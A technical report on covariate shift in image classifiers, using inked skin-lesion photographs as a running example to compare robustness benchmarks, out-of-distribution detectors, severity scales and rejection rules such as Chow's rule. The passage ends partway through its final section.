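# Covariate shift from harmless corruption to unusable input: where robustness ends and out-of-distribution detection begins

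## Covariate shift, robustness and out-of-distribution detection

Covariate shift is a change in a model's inputs while the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. An image classifier trained on sharp daytime photographs faces covariate shift when the camera lens fogs up or night falls. Robustness researchers try to build classifiers that still give the right answer in such conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to flag inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can decline to answer and hand the case to a person. Both fields work with blurred, noisy and marked images, but they can differ on what a system should do with them.

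Suppose a classifier that labels photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign was trained only on photographs without ink. Ink will turn up later, because clinicians sometimes mark the skin with a pen. Suppose also that ink is added to a photograph of a malignant mole in four steps: a dot at the edge of the frame, a line that touches the mole's border, a blot over half the mole, and a blot that hides it completely. The mole is malignant throughout. A dermatologist would read the photograph with the dot exactly as before, but could not diagnose the mole from the last one. At some point between the two, the sensible response changes from diagnosing the mole to asking for another photograph, but it is hard to say where.

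### What shifts

The training distribution p_train(x, y) gives the probability of each pairing of an image x with its correct label y in the source of the training data. It is the product of p(x), the probability of each image, and p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). A distribution shift is any difference between p_train(x, y) and p_test(x, y), the distribution of the data the model receives in use.

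Covariate shift is the case where only the images change:

p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x).

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) both give this formula. The second paper's examples are a daytime vision model used at night, a blurring camera, and more fog than the designers planned for. Such a shift can do harm even though the correct answers follow the same rule as before, because a classifier learns only an approximation of that rule, and the approximation is best where training images were plentiful. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of points on either side of a line. The line does not move, but the points shift close to it, where a small error in the learned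 line causes many mistakes.

Many researchers use the term more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any shift that preserves the label, such as a change from photographs to cartoons. The ink dot is a covariate shift in both the strict and the loose sense, but the two senses no longer agree once ink hides the mole.

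Semantic shift means that inputs come from classes absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a burn sent to the lesion classifier. Anthony and colleagues define it as p_train(y|x) ≠ p_test(y|x) with p(x) roughly unchanged. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, place the change in p(y) and add that p(x) changes as a result. This seems the more natural description, since burns do not look like moles. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for a change in what a label means, so a new medical definition of "malignant" would count. Below, semantic shift means new classes only.

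### Answering anyway

Robustness research corrupts an image, keeps its original label and measures whether the classifier still predicts that label. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) does this for twelve collections of medical images, one of them of skin lesions, by corrupting the test images with software. The corruptions for skin images are noise, blur, JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, and two artefacts (things in the image that are not part of the object of interest): the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves and the characters that a camera prints over a picture. Each corruption has five levels of severity, and the label stays the same at all of them.

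Averaged over the twelve collections, the balanced accuracy of ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 75.4% on clean images to 56.2% on corrupted ones. Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, however rare it is. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, lost much less, falling from 78.9% to 72.0%. A common remedy is to train on corrupted copies of the images. For a smaller network, this raised the classification AUC, a measure of ranking, by 9.2 points on average when training included the same corruptions as the test, and by 4.0 points when the test used kinds of corruption absent from training. The benchmark doesn't let a model refuse an image, so even a diagnosis from a photograph with characters printed across the mole is scored as right or wrong.

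### Score, threshold, rejection

An OOD detector lets a system reject an image instead of reporting the classifier's answer. It computes an OOD score S(x) for each image and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system rejects the image; otherwise, it reports the classifier's answer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of some forty methods, states the rule in this form.

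One of the simplest scores uses the probabilities that the classifier gives to its labels and looks at the largest of them, max_c p(y = c|x). If the lesion classifier gives 0.98 to "malignant", the detector treats the image as ordinary. If it gives 0.55 to "malignant" and 0.45 to "benign", the low maximum counts as a sign of an unusual image. The Mahalanobis score works instead on the network's features, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer:

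S(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

Here e(x) is the row of features for image x, μ_c is the average row for class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance of the training features. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average. Σ⁻¹ makes distance count for less in directions where the training images vary a lot. Both detectors are post-hoc, so engineers can add them to a trained classifier without changing it.

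Neither maximum probability nor feature distance directly measures whether an image came from the training distribution, and Li and colleagues consider this a flaw that refining the methods cannot fix. A low maximum probability means that the classifier cannot choose between its known labels, which also happens with ordinary but ambiguous moles. A large feature distance means that the image is atypical in the features the network learned, but the network learned only features that help separate its own classes. An ink blot could produce unremarkable values on both measures.

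### Measuring a detector

To test a detector, researchers need a labelling rule that marks each test image as "accept" or "reject". Suppose for now that the rule is "reject anything with ink". The test set holds five clean photographs, with invented OOD scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 70, and the four inked versions of the mole, which score 35 (dot), 60 (line), 80 (half covered) and 90 (covered). The detection rate is the share of images labelled "reject" that the detector rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of images labelled "accept" that it rejects. Both rates depend on the threshold.

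| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| 50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |

Lowering the threshold detects more of the inked photographs but also inconveniences more patients whose photographs are clean. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a random image from the reject group scores higher than a random image from the accept group. There are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs here. The dot (35) scores higher than three of the clean photographs, the line (60) higher than four, and the two blots higher than all five, so the AUROC is (3 + 4 + 5 + 5)/20 = 85%. Random guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues got an AUROC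 of only 53.7% when they used the Mahalanobis score to detect dogs with a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, because the network had learned nothing that separates a dog from a cat.

AUROC does not account for how common the unwanted images are. Suppose one photograph in a hundred at a clinic has ink on it, and the clinic uses a detector with the middle row's rates. Out of 10,000 photographs, the detector would reject 75 of the 100 inked ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about 96% of its rejections would be false alarms. For a system in use, a pair of rates at a fixed threshold is more informative, and Hodge and colleagues advise safety engineers to write their requirements as such rates.

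The names of these rates can mislead because papers disagree about which class is "positive". Zhang and colleagues call OOD inputs positive, as a medical test would, while Yang and colleagues call normal inputs positive when they describe how to evaluate anomaly detectors. With the threshold at 50, the "false positive rate" in the example is 20% if OOD is positive (one clean photograph rejected out of five) and 25% if ID is positive (one inked photograph accepted out of four). The popular summary "FPR@95", the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, has the same ambiguity. In so small a test set, 95% means every positive image, and FPR@95 is 40% if OOD is positive and 50% if ID is positive. Papers also differ on the direction of the score. A high score means "unusual" for Zhang and colleagues and "ordinary" for Anthony and colleagues. AUROC stays the same as long as the labels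 and the score are flipped together. Detection rate and false-alarm rate are unambiguous, so this report uses them instead of the "positive" terms from here on.

### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Papers often report results separately for near-OOD and far-OOD inputs. In practice, these terms mean little more than "hard to detect" and "easy to detect", although the names suggest distance from the training data. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten everyday classes, Zhang and colleagues sort inputs by content. They count other photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, which makes "similar content" hard to define, so they ran the detectors and sorted the test sets by how well the detectors did. Far-OOD inputs are therefore easier to detect on ImageNet-1K by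 construction.

Dividing test images into near-OOD and far-OOD groups by content does not always predict how hard they are to detect. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, the maximum-probability detector reached an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, although the far group would be expected to be easier. Anthony and colleagues also found that more familiar-looking marks were easier to detect in their study of coloured ink on skin images, and they note that papers differ widely in how they apply the two terms. Near-OOD results from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same test images.

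### Opposite instructions for one photograph

In *MedMNIST-C*, Di Salvo and colleagues print characters over skin photographs and count an error if the classifier then gets the diagnosis wrong. Anthony and colleagues treat skin photographs with ink on them as out-of-distribution and credit a detector for rejecting them. Printed characters and pen marks are similar artefacts, but a system that diagnosed every marked photograph correctly and rejected none would score perfectly on *MedMNIST-C* and have a detection rate of zero in the ink study.

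Zhang and colleagues firmly favour classifying blurry images over rejecting them. They write that a blurry dog "should be recognized as dog nonetheless", and they object to a rival software library, PyTorch-OOD, because its tests favour detectors that flag such images. They argue that a human annotator would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that rejecting the image discards an answer that may well be correct. Their own formal definition of OOD is hard to reconcile with this position. It counts a second distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the reference distribution has practically none. Read literally, that covers every inked photograph when the training source never produces ink, even a photograph with only a harmless dot.

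Yang and colleagues also treat OOD detection as mainly the detection of new classes, and call detecting covariate shift controversial. They make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model may have to be so conservative that it answers only for samples exactly like its training data. Under that policy, the dot at the edge of the frame would be enough for the model to reject the photograph.

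The conflict can also arise during training, because some methods train the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all labels when it receives an outlier. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) presents a theorem that, for detectors based on the maximum probability, this objective conflicts with accurate classification of covariate-shifted images. Training that flattens the output for unknown classes can also affect the output for a known class in fog. A post-hoc detector avoids this problem because it doesn't change the classifier, but it can still reject images it should accept. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors rely so heavily on covariate shift that they easily mistake altered images of known classes for OOD.

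The nine invented scores show how much the choice of labelling rule matters. With all four inked photographs in the reject group, the AUROC was 85%. Suppose instead that the system should diagnose the mole with the dot and the mole with the line, and reject only the two blots. The blots outscore all seven other photographs, so the AUROC becomes 100%. At a threshold of 50, the detection rate rises from 75% to 100%, and the false-alarm rate rises from 20% to 29%. If the study follows the robustness tradition fully, the reject group is empty, the AUROC can't be computed, and the same threshold produces four false alarms in nine photographs. The detector and its scores are identical in all three cases. Anthony and colleagues address this by declaring their OOD label an operational choice and not claiming that it marks a fixed boundary. Any study of marked or damaged images should include a similar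 declaration, because readers can't interpret an AUROC of 85% without knowing which photographs the system should have rejected.

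## Measuring how far an input has shifted

A rule that accepts the mole with the dot and rejects the mole under the blot has to order the four inked photographs on a scale of severity, from "unchanged" to "ruined". Researchers have built such scales from software presets, camera settings, the strength of an image generator's edits, distances between network features, and models of what normal images look like. These scales can rank the same images differently.

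### Preset levels

The best-known scale comes from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to corrupt ImageNet's validation photographs in fifteen ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five preset levels, numbered 1 to 5, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

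The corruptions aren't equally hard. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object's class more than a change in brightness does. They adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

CE_c = (E_1,c + E_2,c + … + E_5,c) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

E_s,c is a model's error rate on corruption c at level s. A model's score on each corruption is its total error over the five levels, as a percentage of AlexNet's total. ResNet-50 scored 57 on brightness and 89 on glass blur. Dividing by AlexNet's total makes it fairer to average over corruptions, but it can't make the levels comparable, because the errors at all five levels are added together first.

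Figures in *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) can be used to check whether level 3 of one corruption is comparable with level 3 of another. The paper uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of plausible labels for each image. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct label. The researchers used clean images to choose the threshold for including a label, then ran the method on ImageNet-C.

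| Corruption | Coverage, level 3 | Coverage, level 5 | Empty sets, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.1% | 74.6% | 10.3% |
| Elastic distortion | 70.6% | 26.4% | 16.4% |
| Contrast | 60.0% | 5.3% | 75.7% |
| Defocus blur | 50.0% | 22.9% | 49.7% |

Severity levels are not comparable across corruptions. Brightness at level 5 did less damage than any of the other three corruptions at level 3. Contrast was milder than defocus blur at level 3 but far worse at level 5, so applying one correction factor per corruption wouldn't make the levels comparable. At level 5, the method found no label plausible enough for three quarters of the low-contrast images and a tenth of the brightened ones. It returned an empty set for these images, which amounts to declining to answer. Levels therefore rank severity only within a single corruption. An average "at severity 3" mixes mild and serious damage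 in proportions that depend on which corruptions the researchers included.

*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C, the most severe, because the corruption often obscures the object and makes classification impractical. A robustness score averaged over all five levels includes those images, so a classifier scores lower for getting them wrong even though the object may be obscured.

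One remedy is to tie severity to human eyesight. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) replaces the five preset severity levels with a continuous range of visible change. On this scale, networks lagged further behind people than earlier tests had suggested, especially on blur, and tests that covered only part of the range gave biased estimates. The paper also identifies groups of corruptions that affect human perception in similar ways, which reduces the effort of comparing networks with people. On a perceptual scale, two corruptions are equally severe when they are equally visible, but visibility doesn't always match damage to the task. A strong colour cast over a skin photograph is conspicuous but may leave the mole's outline clear, whereas a small blot could hide the one irregular stretch of border that a dermatologist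 needs to see.

### Camera and light settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) used a real camera instead of simulating its effects in software. They displayed 2,000 images from a 200-class subset of ImageNet on a large screen in a darkened room and photographed each one about 100 times, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. They also varied the ISO value (the sensor's sensitivity to light), the shutter speed and the aperture. They photographed half of the images with 64 manual combinations of these settings and the other half with 27, in both lighting conditions, and took further shots with automatic exposure. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

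ImageNet-ES describes the severity of a photograph's shift by its lighting and camera settings, such as lights off, ISO 2000, 1/60 of a second and f/9. Another laboratory can reproduce these settings, and they have a physical meaning that a label such as "level 3" lacks. However, they don't form a single scale from mild to severe. A higher ISO value, a slower shutter and a wider aperture all brighten the picture, so changing one setting can cancel the effect of another on brightness. Two unusual settings may therefore produce a more ordinary photograph than one would.

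Accuracy varied widely across the settings. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 86.3% of the original images correctly and averaged 50.2% over the manual settings in the test half. With the lights on, it reached 79.0% under the best settings and 4.5% under the worst. Automatic exposure gave 32.2%, well below the average manual setting. Switching off the lamps had no fixed severity, because its effect depended on the camera settings. It changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points under automatic exposure, depending on the model, but by as much as 18.2 points under some manual settings.

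People also cannot reliably judge by eye which photographs the classifier will handle well. Some pictures taken with the best settings for the classifier were so bright that people would struggle to make out the object, while some taken with the worst settings were easier for people to read. Baek and colleagues conclude that engineers should tune cameras to suit the classifier. That could backfire where a person takes over the rejected cases, since the person would have to work from photographs tuned for the classifier.

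The experiments also show that testing a model on software corruptions measures something different from testing it on varied camera settings. When Baek and colleagues added two advanced augmentation methods to the training of a ResNet-50, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on the software corruptions in ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on the camera settings in ImageNet-ES.

The maximum-probability detector's OOD score could roughly serve as the missing single number. When Baek and colleagues averaged scores and accuracy over each setting, this detector tended to score photographs as more unusual in settings with lower accuracy. ViM, a newer detector that does better on new classes, failed badly here, scoring photographs as more ordinary when accuracy approached zero.

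The images in ImageNet-ES are photographs of a screen. A screen is flat and gives off its own light, so the photographs miss the way light falls on real, solid objects, which is an acknowledged limitation of the dataset. Some images have also lost the object's essential features, and the camera settings alone aren't enough to identify which images these are.

### Generated shifts and the failure point

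Heavy snow is hard to stage in a laboratory. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generate it in *CNS-Bench* with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text. For each class and each kind of shift, they train a small set of extra weights, known as a LoRA adapter, that pushes the generator from "a picture of a bison" towards "a picture of a bison in heavy snow". A number s controls how strongly the adapter acts:

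θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Here θ stands for the generator's original weights and θ_LoRA for the adapter's. At s = 0 the bison stands in clear weather, and the snow thickens as s grows. The adapter stays off during the first quarter of generation, when the picture's layout is set, so the bison keeps roughly the same pose and position. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, of which eight are styles such as cartoon or tattoo and six are kinds of weather or airborne dust. It includes images at six values of s, from 0 to 2.5.

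Because the same picture exists at every strength, one can look for the point at which a classifier first gets it wrong. Dünkel and colleagues define this failure point as

s = min{S : f(X(S)) ≠ c},

where X(S) is the image at strength S, c is its correct class and f is the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognizes the bison at 0, 0.5 and 1, misses it at 1.5, recognizes it again at 2, and misses it at 2.5. The failure point is 1.5, and the recovery at 2 doesn't count. With steps of 0.5, the true point could lie anywhere between 1 and 1.5.

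The distribution of failure points over many images shows how a classifier breaks down, which an average does not. Failures accumulated gradually in snow, but in the cartoon style most occurred at a strength of around 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers began to choose ImageNet's "comic book" class. If so, the animal in the picture may still have been recognizable, and the failure was partly due to the set of labels available. Which model is most robust also depends on the strength tested. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer beat its competitors at low strength but fell behind them at high strength.

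A generator can also change a picture so much that it no longer shows a bison. Counting the classifier's answer as an error would then be unfair, so Dünkel and colleagues filter out images that no longer show their class. Their filter combines four similarity checks. Two use CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, to compare the picture with the captions "a picture of a bison" and "a picture of a bison in heavy snow". The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, once using CLIP's features and once using those of DINOv2, a network that learned from images alone. They remove the image if two of the four checks flag it.

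On hand-labelled images, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and 12% of those that still did. A filter that used only CLIP's comparison with captions removed 90% and 36%. Images removed by mistake tend to be hard ones, so removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. In a user study, about 1% of the images left in the benchmark didn't show their class.

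The strength s is also an imperfect measure, because doubling it doubles the change to the generator's weights but not necessarily the amount of snow. Each class and shift also has a separately trained adapter, so a strength of 2 for fog on a school bus and a strength of 2 for snow on a bison are no more comparable than level 3 of two different corruptions in ImageNet-C. Dünkel and colleagues add that the generator may change other things along with the snow, and that generated pictures differ from real ones even before any shift is applied.

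### Distance in CLIP's features

Presets, camera settings and adapter strengths all require someone to create the shift on purpose. When nobody has, severity has to be measured from the image itself. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which presents the IS-OOD benchmark. They measure how far an image lies from the training images in CLIP's feature space, separately for semantic and covariate shift.

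One method separates semantic shift from covariate shift by multiplying CLIP's feature vector by a matrix W and treating the first half of the result as semantic and the second half as covariate. It learns W from captions alone, because changing one word in a caption is much easier than changing one property of a photograph. For example, given the captions "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a chair", training adjusts W until the two dog captions are closer together than the two photo captions in the semantic half, and the reverse holds in the covariate half. Training also keeps W close to a pure rotation of the features so that no information is lost. Because CLIP places images and captions in a shared space, the same matrix also works approximately on images.

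Long and colleagues checked the split by classifying ImageNet photographs using each half of the CLIP features. Accuracy was 70.1% with the full features, 67.5% with the semantic half and 7.3% with the covariate half. The separation is good but imperfect, since accuracy with the covariate half is still above the 0.1% expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

The covariate shift of a test image x is its distance to the nearest training image x′ in the covariate half:

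D_cov(x) = min over x′ of dist(x_cov, x′_cov).

D_sem works the same way in the semantic half. In practice, Long and colleagues measure the distance to the tenth-nearest training image, so that it doesn't depend on one odd neighbour. They divide each distance into eight levels and sort 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection, into an 8 × 8 grid. Two corners of the grid are nearly empty, because unusual content and unusual appearance tend to go together in this collection. Only 898 images have the highest semantic level and the lowest covariate level, and none have the reverse.

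#### Why measure degree at all

The argument for the grid is a version of the sorites paradox. Removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, yet after enough removals no heap is left, and nobody can say which grain ended it. Long and colleagues think that "how different must an image be to count as OOD?" is the same kind of question. Benchmarks usually settle it by class names, with odd results. "African bush elephant" can count as a new class when "African elephant" is a known one, and a photograph labelled "athlete" counts as new even if it shows a T-shirt and "T-shirt" is a known class. Long and colleagues therefore propose measuring how far an image has shifted instead of debating whether it counts as OOD.

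This is a good argument against treating any one boundary as natural, but a deployed system still needs a boundary because it has to accept or reject each photograph. The benchmark's AUROC calculation also uses a boundary, since it puts every image from the tested cell of the grid in the reject group and the ordinary ImageNet test images in the accept group. A detector that fails to tell the two groups apart may be behaving sensibly when the tested cell is the one closest to the training data. Long and colleagues also state that a good detector should respond strongly to semantic shift and weakly to covariate shift, which is effectively a labelling rule.

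#### The reversal on generated images

They tested eight post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 classifier. They define sensitivity as the absolute slope of the best-fit line of AUROC against shift level. The table below shows the slope with its sign, taken from the correlations they report, so +5.59 means AUROC rises by about 5.6 points per level.

| Detector | Semantic shift, real images | Covariate shift, real images | Covariate shift, generated images |
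|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +1.71 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +0.75 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | −0.13 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | −1.03 |

On real images, most detectors depended mainly on semantic shift, and covariate shift made images harder to flag for seven of the eight. Since ImageNet-21K contains few drastic styles, Long and colleagues also generated images in 51 styles, from "HDR photo" to "papercut", with 5,000 images in each cell of a second grid. On these images, five of the eight detectors flagged images more easily as covariate shift increased. The Mahalanobis score's performance changed most, from a loss of about two points per level on real images to a gain of almost three on generated ones.

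Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change in appearance makes the content harder to read, so a new class is less noticeable, while a drastic change is noticeable enough for detectors to react to it. Covariate shift would then make detection harder or easier depending on its size. The experiment can't quite establish this, because detectors can also pick up traces of the image generator, although those traces are present at every level and don't by themselves explain a trend. The two grids also measure shift differently. For the generated images, Long and colleagues measured the distance from the text of the prompt to the training images, so a covariate level of 6 in one grid isn't the same amount of shift as a 6 in the other.

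IS-OOD relies entirely on CLIP as what Long and colleagues call a "referee". They assume that CLIP was trained on enough images to assess all those in IS-OOD fairly, and they concede that its image and text features don't align perfectly. GradNorm and RankFeat hardly responded to semantic shift, which Long and colleagues attribute to low-level features that CLIP may be unable to extract. If that is right, some detectors react to image changes that the CLIP-based scale can't measure.

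### How improbable an image is

Another option is to train a model on normal images only and measure how badly a new image fits. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin et al., 2024) does this for sensor faults. Its method, CovariateFlow, blurs the image slightly to get its coarse content x_L, then subtracts this from the original to get the fine detail x_H. It learns p(x_H | x_L), the probability of the detail given the content, with a normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps that can compute exact probability densities. Noise and blur both change the fine detail expected for a given scene, so the model can measure the shift from the image's texture rather than from what the image shows.

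Low probability alone turned out to be a poor sign of damage. Noisy images got low probabilities, as they should, but blurred images looked highly probable, because smooth detail is easy to predict. A second quantity, the size of the gradient of log p (how steeply the log-probability changes when the pixels change), caught blur and colour shifts but missed noise. Viviers and colleagues therefore add the two together, each measured as a distance from its average on normal images:

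NSD(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |g(x) − μ_T| / σ_T.

In the Normalized Score Distance (NSD), g(x) is the size of the gradient, and the μs and σs are averages and standard deviations on the training data. If an image's log-probability is three standard deviations above average and its gradient size is two below, its NSD is 3 + 2 = 5. NSD uses absolute values because an image that is much more probable than average also counts as unusual.

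On a 200-class version of ImageNet-C, the AUROC for telling corrupted from clean images with NSD rose from 64.2% at level 1 to 80.0% at level 5. With log-probability alone, the AUROC averaged 25.5% over the levels, far worse than guessing. NSD therefore tracks severity, but Viviers and colleagues observe that it rises at different rates for different corruptions, and they leave aligning the scores with image quality to future work. If a noisy image and a blurred image both have an NSD of 5, they are equally atypical, but their quality may differ.

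Their definition of covariate shift also fits some damage badly. It requires the coarse content to keep its distribution while the fine detail changes, and a change in coarse content counts as semantic shift. A large ink blot is coarse content, so the blot over half the mole would be closer to a new class than to a covariate shift, although the ink doesn't change whether the mole is malignant.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) doubt that any single number is enough. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they prove that for almost any score, different distributions of images can have exactly the same distribution of scores. In outline, if an inked photograph and a blurred photograph both score 60, one can make the inked one more common and the blurred one rarer by the same amount. The histogram of scores stays the same, so no test that uses only the score can detect the change.

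Their alternative, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained to remove noise from images. DISC adds noise to the test image at several levels, removes it with the model each time, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions by pixel error, structural similarity, perceptual similarity, texture and other measures. This gives one number for each measure at each noise level. An image with the wrong texture and an image with the wrong overall structure should produce different patterns of numbers, even if they are equally unusual.

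Jaziri and colleagues tested this by training a small classifier to name the kind of shift from DISC's list of numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the shifts included mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, and photographs of butterflies. DISC got 71.3% right, against 52.9% for the best single score. But a list of ten ordinary OOD scores got 70.8%, so most of the gain there came from having many numbers rather than from the diffusion model. On ImageNet the diffusion model did make a difference, with 62.0% against 33.7%. The proof doesn't favour DISC in particular, since its argument also applies to a list of numbers whenever different images share the same list. DISC also takes more computation than an ordinary detector, and the classifier needs labelled examples of every shift it has to name. The method identifies the kind of shift but doesn't rank shifts from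 mild to severe.

### Severity for the image and severity for the task

Corruption level, camera settings, distance in CLIP's features, NSD and DISC profile all measure change in the image without taking the task into account. Suppose a line of ink crosses the border of a mole in a photograph. The ink can interfere with a diagnosis, but it is harmless if the system only has to identify which part of the body the photograph shows. All five measurements are the same for both tasks. They are useful for ordering test images and for describing a test so that others can repeat it, but a threshold on any of them is meaningful for diagnosis only after someone has checked how it relates to diagnostic performance.

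The failure point does change with the task, because it depends on the correct answer c. It also depends on the classifier f, so a low value could mean either that the evidence was gone or that the classifier was too weak to use it. A correct answer doesn't show that the evidence was still there, because a classifier that must choose between "malignant" and "benign" can be right about a fully covered mole by luck. Dünkel and colleagues' filter helps distinguish missing evidence from a weak classifier, because it checks whether the object is still visible using CLIP and DINOv2 rather than the classifier under test. But it checks only for the presence of the class, so a picture can pass as "a mole" long after the ink has hidden the part of the border on which the diagnosis depends.

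## When an artefact removes the evidence the task needs

Suppose a melanoma differs from a harmless mole only in one irregular stretch of border, and a blot of ink hides that stretch. The photograph now looks the same as one of the harmless mole with the same blot, so any classifier must give both photographs the same answer. A shift is task-invalidating when it leaves too little evidence in the input for anyone to do the task reliably.

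Corruption added without regard to the diagnosis can't raise the best achievable accuracy. If some classifier did better on inked photographs than any classifier does on clean ones, anyone with clean photographs could add ink to them, run that classifier, and beat the best classifier for clean photographs, which is a contradiction. The argument doesn't hold if clinicians mostly mark the moles that worry them, because the ink itself then carries information about the diagnosis, and a classifier can learn to treat "marked" as "malignant".

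Restoration software can't recover the lost evidence. A generative model may fill the blotted area with a convincing mole, but it takes the pattern from other people's moles. Nothing computed from the damaged image alone can contain more information about the label than that image does, a general result known as the data-processing inequality.

The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a second photograph or the patient's records, but not every extra source helps. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SnapBench*, tested systems that receive a phone photograph with a short question and search a gallery for the object shown. Damage to the photograph hurt performance most when it removed or obscured the details that identify the object, and the question rarely made up for the loss. "What flower is this?" could be asked about every flower in the gallery, and on clean photographs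 many systems did better without the question.

### Adding noise to one number

A toy example shows how evidence drains away. Let the label Y be +1 (malignant) or −1 (benign) with equal odds, and let the "image" be a single number X, equal to Y plus normally distributed noise with variance 0.25. Corruption adds more noise, independent of the rest, with variance s². The best classifier answers +1 when X is positive and −1 when it is negative, however large s is. It is right unless the noise pushes X across zero, so its accuracy is

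Φ(1/√(0.25 + s²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the label for a particular input x:

p(Y = +1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x / (0.25 + s²))).

| s | Best possible accuracy | p(Y = +1) at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 81.4% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 68.6% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 59.8% | 0.53 |

Accuracy falls smoothly towards 50% as s increases but never reaches it. Even at s = 4, the best classifier is almost ten percentage points above chance. No value of s marks the point where the evidence disappears, so calling an artefact "task-invalidating" requires choosing a minimum acceptable accuracy. A clinic that requires 80% accuracy can accept s = 1 but not s = 2, while one that requires 95% can't accept even s = 1.

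The corruption causes a covariate shift in the loose sense at every value of s, because it never changes an object's class Y. The strict definition requires p(y|x) to stay the same, and the last column of the table shows that it changes. An input of 1 used to be almost certainly malignant, but at s = 2 the odds that it is malignant are about 8 to 5.

A classifier trained at s = 0 doesn't adjust for the change in s. Its answers are still the best available, because the sign of X still determines the best answer, but its probabilities are badly wrong. At s = 2, it gives one class a probability of at least 90% for about 91% of inputs, yet it classifies only 68.6% of all inputs correctly.

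Papers on image corruption often overlook this difference. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) apply six artificial distortions to photographs and describe the result as a covariate shift in which P(Y|X) stays the same. They also tuned the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Each photograph keeps its label, but it is unclear what an unchanged P(Y|X) would mean here. In the toy example, x = 1 can occur with or without corruption, so one can compare the label probabilities in the two cases. A photograph covered with 1,200 small stickers practically never occurs among ordinary photographs, so there is no probability from the uncorrupted case to compare with.

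### Chow's rule

The toy example gives the accuracy available at each level of noise but not when a system should decline to answer. For that, one needs the cost of declining. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, sets the cost of a wrong answer at 1, of a right answer at 0 and of a rejection at c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should therefore reject the input when 1 − p is greater than c, or equivalently when

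max_y p(y|x) < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, five rejections cost as much as one wrong diagnosis, and the system answers only when it is at least 80% sure. With two classes, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a system with c of 0.5 or more never rejects anything. These are the shares of inputs that the rule rejects in the toy example, using the correct probabilities:

| s | Rejected at c = 0.2 | Rejected at c = 0.4 |
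|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 12% |
| 2 | 80% | 29% |
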